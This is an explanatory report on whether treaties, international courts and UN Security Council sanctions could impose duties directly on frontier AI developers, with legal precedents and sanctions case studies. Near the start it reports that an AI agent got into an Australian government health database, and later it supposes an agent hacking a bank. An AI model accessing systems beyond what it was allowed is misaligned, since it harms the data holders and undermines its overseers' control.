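# Can international institutions bind private AI developers directly, without going through states?

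## What it would mean to bind a company directly

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies can do this, and most of them are based in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. Their products work almost everywhere, and the effects of their accidents also cross borders. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already argued that national regulation may not manage the risks even inside the state that regulates, because people can access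 a model from any country and its failures spill over borders.

International law is poorly suited to governing private AI developers. States make most of it for themselves, and its main instrument, the treaty, normally binds only the governments that join. A company is a non-state entity, meaning an organisation, like a charity or an armed group, that is neither a state nor part of one. A government that wants a say over a foreign frontier developer therefore usually has to go through another government, which may not want to help. This is why there is interest in whether an international body could impose obligations on the company itself.

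This report uses "international institution" fairly broadly. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, applies the term to formal organisations such as the World Health Organization, treaty secretariats, and informal groups of states such as the G7. All of these have states as members. But a company can also face pressure from a private network that sets conditions for its members, or from one large government applying its own law abroad. The review treats the government route as a separate approach to governing AI. This report includes both because they account for much of what changes company behaviour across borders.

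### Direct and indirect binding

Indirect binding means that a rule binds states, which must then impose it on companies through their own law. Governments negotiate the rule and promise one another to follow it. Each government then has to ratify the agreement, pass a law that applies the rule to companies, give an agency the power to inspect and punish, and use that power when needed. In civil aviation, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopts safety standards for states, and national aviation authorities apply them to airlines.

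Regulation through states can fail at any stage. A government may stay out of the agreement, write a weak law, or never enforce a good one. For AI, the most important government is that of the host state, where a company has its legal seat or keeps its main staff and computers, because that state can coerce the company. If the United States stayed outside a treaty on frontier models, the other parties could still regulate what American companies sell in their own markets, but they could not send inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

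A rule made by a body above the state binds a company directly when it applies to the company without national legislation. Enforcing such a rule may still require a national court or police force, because international organisations generally have neither of their own. Whether a rule applies directly is therefore a separate question from whether it can be enforced without the host state.

People use "binding" to mean legal duty, consent or practical pressure. A company has a legal duty when a court or regulator could find it in breach of a rule whether or not it agreed to that rule, as with tax law. Consent alone is weaker. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral consented to the declaration by signing it, though a French safety group thinks it lacks teeth. An example of practical pressure is a company's only supplier of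 advanced chips insisting on some safety practice. The company will probably adopt it, even if no law requires it and the company has signed nothing.

These can occur together or separately. A contract, for instance, starts with consent and produces a legal duty. But a very rich frontier developer can ignore a valid legal duty for years if nobody can collect the fine, and it may change its conduct within a week because a bank or a cloud provider threatens to drop it.

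### Four questions and a test case

Four questions help to pull these things apart in any particular arrangement.

1. Who writes the rule? It may be a conference of states, the staff of an international body, one powerful government, or the companies themselves.
2. What brings the company under it? Possibilities include its nationality, its signature, its sales in some market and its need for a service that others control.
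3. Who detects a breach? This is hard for any rule about what goes on inside a developer's own computers, where outsiders see only what the developer shows them.
4. Who imposes the cost, and which state can block that?

International aviation rules reach airlines through states. States write the standards together, and a national licence brings the airline under them. National inspectors look for breaches, and the national authority can ground the fleet. The host state could block all of this, but it has good reason not to, since other countries may close their airports to airlines from a state with poor oversight. There is not yet any comparable pressure on states to enforce rules for frontier models.

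Suppose a frontier developer based in the United States has trained a new model and plans to release it. Before the release, an outside evaluator asks for enough access to test whether the model could, for example, help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. The company refuses and releases the model anyway. The evaluator knows about the refusal at once, so detection is easy. The remaining questions are whether the refusal broke any rule that applied to the company, and whether anyone could make refusing worse for the company than granting access.

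In 2023, Ho and colleagues sketched four possible international bodies for AI. One was a joint safety project that would bring leading researchers together to work on advanced models, though they warned that it could struggle to get adequate access to the models. Another, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They cited as precedents the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. All three deal mainly with states. Even under this fairly ambitious plan, then, a developer's duties would come largely from national law, and Ho and colleagues listed getting states to take part among the main difficulties.

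### Where governments stand

Heads of government have already asked for roughly the access that the company in the example withholds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. The signatories make three requests:

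- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who get "sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
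- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The Call's request to companies includes the word "mandatory" but doesn't specify who would impose the requirement. The proposed institution would convene states, and the leaders commit only to exploring it. The Call answers the four questions only in part. Political leaders wrote it, but nothing brings an American developer under it. An evaluator could report a developer's refusal, but nobody could then impose a penalty.

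Who signed matters as much as what they signed. At the launch there were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, among them the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. By the next day the count stood at 21 countries plus the Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The launch list had nobody from the United States or China, so the two most important host states were both missing. (France and the United Kingdom were missing from it as well.)

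The American absence is easy to explain. At a Security Council briefing on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump took the same position at a summit in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's absence is harder to explain, because its ambassador took the opposite position from Kratsios at the Council, and Xi Jinping urged the two countries at the Shenzhen summit to coordinate on safety.

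On 23 November, the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though he leaves office at the end of December. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. That may well be worthwhile, but it does not give evaluators access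 to a laboratory in California. If states ever agree on the framework, it would most likely bind governments first.

The most direct proposal in Bridgetown came from the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and allAfrica quotes her as wanting the switch to be "a condition of the sale". This would bind a company by contract, without Washington having to pass a law. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power, so a developer that disliked the clause could choose not to sell there. Many small states asking for the same clause together would have more leverage, as would one very large market.

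The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). But by mid-November, neither had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Who holds the brakes

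People who want international rules to apply directly to companies start from the fact that a developer's managers decide when to train a model, who tests it and when to release it. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not equipped for this. The companies' own behaviour lends him some support. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea. If a few executives could slow the whole field, it seems perverse to spend years negotiating with nearly two hundred governments that lack that power.

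Host states may also be unreliable enforcers. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the geopolitical rewards of leading in AI may discourage states from regulating it properly. Under indirect binding, the host government is usually the only one that can compel its developers, and a government that regards them as national assets is poorly suited to that role.

One objection is that none of this gives an international body the power to compel a company. Although Mottley is interested in conditions of sale, she told the summit that only governments prepared to write rules and pass laws could curb such concentrated power, allAfrica reported. If a developer in San Francisco ignores an international evaluator, only American officials can seize its assets there, withdraw a permit or enforce a court order. A host state could also forbid its companies to cooperate, for example by treating a model's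 inner workings as a national security secret. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond hosting discussions depends on persuading the US government and its allies to value one, which he called "an extremely uphill task". He also said that companies keep calling for governments to act together but fail to take part in any meaningful way when the UN discusses AI.

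Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, combined the two positions in the same article, saying that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few governments that host them. That seems about right for who can stop a training run, but less clearly so for who can impose consequences on a company. The host state has a monopoly on physical force in its own territory, but it does not have exclusive control over a developer's foreign customers, its overseas bank accounts or the imported chips and data-centre equipment used to train and run its models. *International AI Institutions* gives export controls on the chip supply chain as a case where one government's domestic decision directly shapes AI development elsewhere.

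The claim that only host states can coerce developers is strong if coercion means inspectors and court orders, but much weaker if it includes losing a market or a supplier. How much weaker depends partly on how the host state reacts. A government that objects to how other states treat its companies can retaliate with tariffs or export limits, and those states may then back down even if they were only restricting access to their own markets.

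## Treaties and courts that address companies

States could write a treaty that places duties directly on frontier developers. Nothing in international law forbids this, and states have done it for a few other industries. A 1963 convention makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for damage from an accident there, even if the operator is a private company. A 1969 convention similarly makes shipowners liable for damage from oil their vessels spill. Polackova Van der Ploeg (2020), in *The Functional Threshold*, also points to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which forbids both states and companies from claiming any part of the deep seabed. Her other examples include a 2008 act of the West African bloc ECOWAS that requires investors to assess the social and environmental impact of their projects and to respect human rights at work.

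Each of these exceptions covers only one region or one kind of business, and the nuclear and oil conventions rely on national courts to award damages. States have never agreed on a treaty that sets general duties for companies, despite about fifty years of attempts.

### Legal personality

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law and, in its fuller form, to bring claims. States have it automatically. In 1949 the International Court of Justice had to advise whether the UN could claim compensation after gunmen killed its mediator in Jerusalem. It found that the UN also had legal personality, because member states had given it tasks it could not carry out otherwise. It added that the subjects of a legal system need not all have the same rights. A company could therefore have limited legal personality without having the status of a state.

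Whether international law can bind companies directly is disputed. According to Polackova Van der Ploeg, the leading textbooks place companies outside binding international law, except in a few special cases. On that view, a treaty about corporate conduct can bind companies only indirectly.

She thinks there are now too many special cases for this to be a good description. Newspapers and companies hold rights under human rights treaties; the *Sunday Times*, for example, won a case against the United Kingdom in 1979. Airlines have rights and duties under aviation agreements. Since the early 1990s, the UN Security Council has also imposed obligations on rebel groups and other non-state entities. To explain why only some entities have such duties, she proposes a "functional threshold": states address an entity directly when they think a legal regime cannot work without controlling that entity's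 conduct or securing its help.

Frontier developers seem to meet this threshold, since no scheme for testing frontier models could work without them. But the threshold depends on what states perceive, so a reluctant state need not accept any argument based on it. Her detailed evidence comes from Security Council measures in places such as Angola, Kosovo and Syria, where the government often could not control the groups concerned. The United States, by contrast, could regulate its developers if it chose to, so it has little reason to let anyone else do so.

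The argument about companies' legal personality may matter less than its prominence in the literature suggests. If enough states wanted a treaty that bound companies, they could write one and give companies whatever personality it required, but getting states to want such a treaty has been the harder problem.

### Attempts at general rules

In the early 1970s it emerged that ITT, an American telecommunications company, had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. The UN set up a Commission on Transnational Corporations in 1974, and governments began negotiating a code of conduct a few years later. Developing countries wanted binding rules, including a ban on meddling in politics. The United States and other Western governments wanted a voluntary code that also protected companies from host governments, above all by guaranteeing compensation for seized property. The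 two sides never agreed. During the debt crisis of the 1980s many developing countries began competing for foreign investment and lost interest in restraining it, and the negotiators gave up in 1992. Something similar could happen with AI, because governments that might join a strict treaty also want data centres.

The next attempt came from the UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of independent experts. In 2003 it approved draft Norms that would have directly obliged companies to protect human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence", with UN monitoring and compensation for victims. The main global business lobbies, the International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers, objected that the Norms shifted governments' duties onto private firms. Several governments, including those of the United States and the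 United Kingdom, also opposed them. The Sub-Commission answered to the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were states. In 2004 the Commission noted that it had never asked for the draft, declared that the draft had "no legal standing" and told the Sub-Commission not to do any monitoring under it.

In 2005 the UN appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to find a way forward. He dropped the Norms and wrote the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which give states a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and give companies a "responsibility to respect" human rights. The word "responsibility" was chosen deliberately, and the text expressly disclaims any new obligations in international law. Companies should carry out due diligence by looking for the harm their business may do and acting on what they find. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch,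 among others, criticised the draft as too weak. The Human Rights Council nevertheless endorsed the principles unanimously in 2011, a decision that the head of the UN's expert group on the subject called historic, according to UN Geneva (2012). The vote would probably not have been unanimous if the principles had bound companies.

Some governments still wanted a treaty, and in June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the UN Human Rights Council to set up a working group to draft a legally binding instrument on transnational corporations and other businesses. Twenty members, including China, voted in favour. Fourteen voted against, including the United States, Japan and the EU countries on the Council, and thirteen abstained. Opponents feared that a treaty would undermine the Guiding Principles. They also disliked the focus on transnational companies, which could give a multinational duties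 that its local competitors didn't have. The United States boycotted the early sessions. The EU attended the first one, in 2015, and asked for a panel on the Guiding Principles and a mandate that covered all businesses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Working group on TNCs and other businesses finally adopts programme of work*.

The negotiators considered binding companies directly. In 2017 the Ecuadorian chair's list of "elements" for the treaty included obligations for companies themselves. The first full draft, a year later, put the duties on states instead, and later drafts have done the same. Each state would have to make companies liable under its own law and give victims access to its courts. The Binding Treaty, as campaigners call it, would therefore bind companies only indirectly. Even CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development charities that wants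 a strong text, asks for corporate accountability "under State regulation".

The working group's twelfth session ended in Geneva on 16 October 2026 without a treaty. States unanimously approved the chair's plan for a new draft, three more consultations and another round of talks in October 2027, according to Rusca (2026), in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*. The main disagreements have not changed much:

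- Palestine, Colombia and Mexico want broader wording that covers all business activity, while Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia want narrower wording, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (2026). Business representatives at the same meeting in May tried to dismiss the whole process.
- The EU had failed for the eleventh time to agree on a negotiating mandate by the October 2025 session, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted. Its delegates could comment but could not formally negotiate.
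- At that session the British delegation said that it remained committed to the Guiding Principles (the UK Government's *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*).

Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reported growing support in the Geneva talks for a more ambitious idea, an international court that could judge transnational companies. Cuba and Palestine spoke in favor of it in October, and the campaign behind the proposal says that other delegations showed interest. Rusca points out that this is far from an agreement. Neither Cuba nor Palestine hosts a frontier developer, and a court with only such states as members would need others to seize a developer's assets.

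### Companies in the dock

Existing international courts mostly cannot try companies. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, limits the court to "natural persons", meaning human beings. France proposed including companies during the negotiations but withdrew the proposal. Many countries did not recognise corporate crime in their own law at the time. Because the court was supposed to act only where national courts failed to, those countries could not have kept a company's case out of the international court by trying it at home. The court can still try a company's managers as individuals, but only for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

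The Special Tribunal for Lebanon went further, in a very small case. The UN and Lebanon had planned the tribunal together, and the Security Council brought it into being in 2007, to try those responsible for killing the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. In January 2013 the newspaper *Al-Akhbar* published details of people whom it presented as the tribunal's confidential witnesses. The tribunal charged the newspaper's owner, Akhbar Beirut, and its editor with contempt, for knowingly interfering with the administration of justice. A judge first held that he had no power over companies, but an appeals panel overruled him. In 2016 he convicted both defendants, and fined the company €6,000 and the editor €20,000. (The same judge had acquitted a television company, Al Jadeed, in a similar case the year before.)

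It is unclear whether Akhbar Beirut ever paid. Its editor rejected the tribunal's legitimacy, and the judges in the Netherlands could not collect money in Beirut without Lebanon's help. The case shows that international judges can convict a company when their rules allow it. It is much weaker evidence that they could try companies for serious crimes, because courts generally claim a power to punish people who disrupt their proceedings. The fine was also far too small to show whether a rich defendant would obey.

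The Malabo Protocol, which the African Union adopted in 2014, has the broadest clause on corporate crime. It would add a criminal chamber to the planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights and give it jurisdiction over "legal persons, with the exception of States". It would also let prosecutors prove a company's intent from its policy, and its knowledge by combining what different employees knew. This would matter for any large developer whose staff each knew only part of the story. But the protocol needs fifteen ratifications and has far fewer. Its list of crimes includes genocide, money laundering and the dumping of hazardous waste, but none of them obviously covers the release of an unsafe model.

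National courts can also apply international law to companies, and Canada's Supreme Court came close to doing so in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers said that their country's military conscription system had forced them to work at a mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. They sued Nevsun in British Columbia for breaches of customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty. Canadian courts treat these rules as part of Canadian law. Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the claims, arguing that customary law does not bind companies.

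The court voted five to four to let these claims go to trial. The majority held that it was not "plain and obvious" that companies enjoy a blanket exclusion from liability for breaking the most basic international norms, such as the ban on slavery. It did not decide whether Nevsun was liable, or what a company would owe if it were. The dissenting judges thought that customary law clearly did not reach companies and that legislators should decide whether to create such liability. The parties settled later that year for an undisclosed sum, before any court had resolved the disagreement.

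American judges have been more reluctant to hold companies liable under international law. In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that victims could not sue foreign companies under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law that lets foreigners bring some claims under international law. The ruling did not decide whether victims could sue American companies.

### Does human rights law already cover AI?

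All this might matter less if states already had a legal duty to control frontier developers, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They start from the right to life, which requires governments to actively protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They then add the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the probability is above zero. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must therefore regulate AI development.

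The duty they describe falls on states, so a company that ignored the risk would not be in breach. This again binds companies indirectly, but the obligation to regulate would already exist, so states would not have to negotiate it.

The argument is attractive but depends on the contested step of treating precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues take that step, while acknowledging that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. A government could also accept the argument and still deny that it required outside evaluation of models, since a duty to regulate leaves governments much choice over how to do it. Enforcement against the two main host states, the United States and China, would also be difficult. The United States has joined the main treaty on civil and political rights but has not accepted its procedure for individual complaints. China signed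 the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One treaty deals with AI specifically. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The negotiators disagreed over how far it should cover private companies, and they settled on a two-track rule:

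1. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf.
2. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

The declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) show how much this leaves to each government. Norway will apply the main obligations to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other measures but hasn't said what they are. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. A developer's duties would therefore differ between countries, and would come from national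 or EU law in each.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The United States signed under President Biden, but US ratification looks very unlikely before 2029 given the Trump administration's hostility to global AI rules. China has not signed.

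### Refusing the evaluator

None of these instruments would make it unlawful for an American developer to refuse an outside evaluator before a release. The Guiding Principles come closest, since due diligence clearly includes testing a dangerous product, but they carry no penalty. A claimant who relied on *Nevsun* would need a norm as widely accepted as the ban on slavery, and there is no such norm about testing models. Even if the United States ratified the AI convention, it could choose mild measures for private companies. The convention also largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which is when the evaluator asks for access.

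A better treaty could fill the gap in the rules by requiring developers to admit qualified evaluators before release and making them liable for damage if they refuse. The United States would probably not join, but the 1969 oil spill convention suggests that the treaty could still work. States that joined that convention must require any ship arriving with more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to carry insurance against spills, whatever flag the ship flies. The United States never joined, but an American tanker needs the insurance to unload in Rotterdam. Governments could similarly admit only frontier models that an approved evaluator had tested. However, a model is harder to stop at a border than a tanker, particularly if the developer has published its weights for anyone to download.

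## United Nations sanctions on companies and other non-state entities

The UN Security Council can create legal duties without a new treaty. A binding resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Once it passes, every UN member state must carry it out, including those not on the Council. The Council has repeatedly used this power to make governments freeze the money of named companies. It therefore appears to be the international body best placed to coerce a frontier developer.

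### Where the power comes from

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Security Council's coercive powers. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a situation threatens the peace. Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, usually sanctions. Article 25 commits UN members to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that commitment priority over their obligations under other treaties.

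Much of what the Council writes, however, is not binding. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a text leaves the least doubt that it is binding when it determines that there is a threat, states that the Council is "acting under Chapter VII", and uses the verb "decides". A paragraph in which the Council only "urges" something creates no duty, even if the resolution cites Chapter VII. Diplomats sometimes leave the wording vague to get a text through, so a resolution on AI could use stern language without binding anyone.

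The term "threat to the peace" is broad. As Polackova Van der Ploeg notes, the Council has applied it to terrorism, to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in 2014 to an outbreak of Ebola. An AI model that helps people make a virus could probably qualify too. The wording of Article 25 is a bigger obstacle to binding companies, because it mentions only member states.

### Whether a resolution can bind a private party

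The International Court of Justice's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010) comes closest to an answer. Kosovo had declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and some governments argued that this violated Security Council Resolution 1244, under which the UN had administered the territory since 1999. The Court found that the resolution mostly created duties for states and UN officials. The resolution also demanded that the Kosovo Liberation Army and other armed groups stop their attacks, but it did not forbid anyone to declare independence. Nor did it address demands to the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name, as earlier resolutions had. The Court therefore found no breach. It held that judges must establish "on a case-by-case basis" for whom the Council meant to create duties, with the wording as an important clue.

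That test is about what the Council intended. The Court did not say whether the Council has the power to bind private parties. Polackova Van der Ploeg takes the silence as favorable to her view, since the judges could have questioned that power and did not. Borlini, in *The Security Council and Non-State Domestic Actors*, is more cautious. He counted 335 demands that the Council addressed to armed groups, individuals and other private parties under Chapter VII between 1990 and 2019, and found no government that officially dissented. He thinks this shows that governments tolerate the practice, but does not prove that the Charter gives resolutions direct legal effect on private parties in general.

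Some lawyers see the demands as mere reminders of existing duties, since the laws of war already bind armed groups. Borlini replies that some demands go further. In 2017, for example, the Council told armed groups in Congo to stop illegally exploiting natural resources, which no general rule of international law forbids private groups to do. He finds the strongest legal basis in Article 40, which lets the Council call on "the parties concerned" to accept provisional measures. Such measures can only freeze a situation, not resolve it. On that reasoning, a demand that a developer postpone a release might barely qualify as provisional. A permanent duty to admit evaluators would not, and would have to rest on a more contested reading of Article 41.

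Almost all the examples on both sides of this argument concern armed groups. A 2014 Security Council resolution ordered "undertakings and entities" associated with Al-Qaida to disarm, along with its fighters, but that is a poor precedent for ordinary businesses. Borlini calls the Council's influence on companies "mediated" because it reaches them through governments.

### How a company gets onto a list

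Listing, the act of putting a named person or entity on a sanctions list, is the Council's usual way of reaching a company. The details vary between sanctions regimes, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. A state proposes a name and explains its reasons to the committee that runs the regime. It often draws on the work of a panel of experts, the investigators whom the UN appoints to follow how a regime is working.
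2. The committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, decides by consensus. The chair circulates the proposal, and the name goes on the list if nobody objects within a set time (ten working days for the Al-Qaida list). Any member can block it, so in a committee even Council members without a veto have something very like one.
3. States freeze the company's assets in their territory and forbid people there to give it more. British law gives effect to UN listings automatically. The US Treasury makes its own designations under American law.
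4. Banks check their customers and payments against the national lists and block any match, because a national regulator can fine them if they don't. (Sometimes the banks are the targets, as when SWIFT, the payment-messaging network, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.)
5. The company asks for removal. It can write to a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat, which passes the request on, or persuade a government to take up its case. The committee decides, again by consensus.

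When the UN lists a company for sanctions, states must freeze its assets, and national law passes that duty to banks. The UN does not handle the company's money or order the company to do anything. A listing therefore binds the company indirectly, although an international committee picks the target. Listing is frightening because every state has to act, so the company should have nowhere to move its accounts.

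### Two gold traders in Kampala

On 29 March 2007 the committee for the Congo sanctions listed two gold exporters in Uganda's capital, Machanga and Uganda Commercial Impex (UCI). UN experts had followed gold from the militia-run mines of Ituri, in eastern Congo, to their doors. Neither company had armed anyone. The committee's reasoning was that they regularly bought from Congolese traders with close ties to the militias, and that this amounted to assisting illegal armed groups in breach of an arms embargo. (An earlier UN panel had named dozens of companies that it said breached OECD rules in Congo, but that list froze nobody's assets.)

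The freeze had some effect. In 2010 the London bullion arm of a Canadian bank froze assets of Machanga's held in a Dubai refiner's account, and by January 2011 UCI's accounts in Kampala had closed permanently. But the committee had listed the companies without listing their owners, and the UN's entries for both firms later recorded that the people behind them were still buying gold from eastern Congo. Early in 2014 the experts estimated that smugglers took about 98 per cent of the gold from Congo's small-scale mines out of the country, most of it through Uganda.

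A gold trader who loses one company can start another, because the trade needs only scales, cash and contacts. A frontier AI developer would find this much harder, since it depends on data centres, a steady supply of chips and a few thousand employees with rare skills. An asset freeze that banks and suppliers respected would probably stop its work within weeks, but the Security Council may be unable to agree to impose one.

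The Congo regime also produced something close to a standard of conduct for companies. Resolution 1952 of 2010 directed the committee, when it considered listing anyone for trading in Congolese minerals, to take into account whether that party had exercised due diligence over its suppliers. This did not give importers a duty under international law to check where their gold came from, but an importer that never checked ran a greater risk of being listed. Borlini counts 64 per cent of the sanctions regimes then in force as regulatory tools, meaning that they try to shape future behaviour as well as punish past conduct. In principle the Council could do the same for AI by counting a record of outside evaluation in a developer's favour. The threat of listing would have to be credible, however, and the Congo committee has rarely listed ordinary businesses.

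### A fleet with new names

In July 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean freighter, the *Chong Chon Gang*, on its way home from Cuba. Under more than 200,000 bags of sugar, inspectors found two MiG-21 fighter jets, missile parts and other weapons. The UN panel of experts for North Korea established that a Pyongyang firm, Ocean Maritime Management (OMM), had operated the ship and helped arrange the concealed shipment. The UN sanctions committee listed OMM on 28 July 2014, which required states to freeze its assets.

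OMM's main assets were ships, and the panel reported in early 2015 that thirteen of the fourteen vessels the company controlled had changed their registered owners and managers since the listing. Most also had new names. The company's name had almost disappeared from the international shipping database, but its vessels still visited foreign ports and its agents worked in at least ten countries, including China, Japan, Singapore and Peru. Mexico, however, held one ship that had run aground on a reef off its coast.

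The Council responded in March 2016 by listing the ships themselves. Resolution 2270 named 31 ships and gave their identification numbers, which a vessel keeps for life even if its owners rename it. Within days the Philippines had impounded one of them, the *Jin Teng*. China, a permanent member of the Council, then objected that four of the ships, including the *Jin Teng*, did not belong to OMM, and the committee took those four off the list before the end of the month.

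A prosecution in Singapore shows how much depends on national law. A local company, Chinpo Shipping, paid about $72,000 for the *Chong Chon Gang* to pass through the Panama Canal. A court fined it S$180,000 in 2016, partly under the regulations that put the UN sanctions into Singaporean law. The next year the High Court overturned that part of the ruling, leaving only a fine for moving money without a licence. The regulations covered support for North Korea's nuclear-related programmes, and the prosecution had not shown that the old Cuban jets on board contributed to them.

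Nobody at the UN now does the work that exposed OMM. The Council had to renew the North Korea panel's mandate every year, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members had voted in favour and China abstained. The panel, which closed at the end of April, had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it does not report to the Council and Russia calls it illegitimate. The sanctions remain in force, since lifting them would take a new resolution that any permanent member could veto. If an AI resolution relied on international inspectors, a permanent member could likewise veto each renewal of their mandate, leaving the rules in force with nobody to check compliance.

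### Kadi and fair process

States carry out UN listings through their own law, so their courts can strike down the measures that implement them. The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its Al-Qaida list in October 2001, and a Swedish foundation linked to Al Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network, in November. The EU froze the assets of both, although neither had seen any evidence or had a hearing. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as far as it concerned them. The court held that EU law must respect fundamental rights even when it implements a Security Council resolution, and that the EU had given the two no real chance to defend themselves. It did not rule on the resolution itself.

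The EU kept Kadi on its own list after sending him a brief summary of the reasons. He sued again, and in July 2013 he won the final appeal. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list.

The Council responded mainly by creating an Ombudsperson in December 2009, an independent official who gathers information on a removal request, hears the petitioner and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the matter to the Council. This reverses the usual consensus rule, under which one objection keeps a name on the list. Dozens of people and entities have come off the Al-Qaida list through the Ombudsperson. But the office covers only that list, so UCI, Machanga and OMM have had only the focal point.

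A frontier developer could afford better lawyers than almost anyone the UN has listed. Governments would be reluctant to disclose the evidence against it if that evidence came from intelligence agencies or contained details of a dangerous capability, as it might. European courts would probably not let an asset freeze based on undisclosed evidence stand for long. Any sanctions regime for AI would therefore need a proper appeal process from the beginning, which would make it slower.

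### Resolution 1540 as a model

Unlike sanctions lists, which deal with one target at a time, Resolution 1540 sets general rules. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to passing weapons technology to other countries. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control related materials through measures such as tracking, guarding and export checks. The resolution has no end date and covers states that never joined the weapons treaties.

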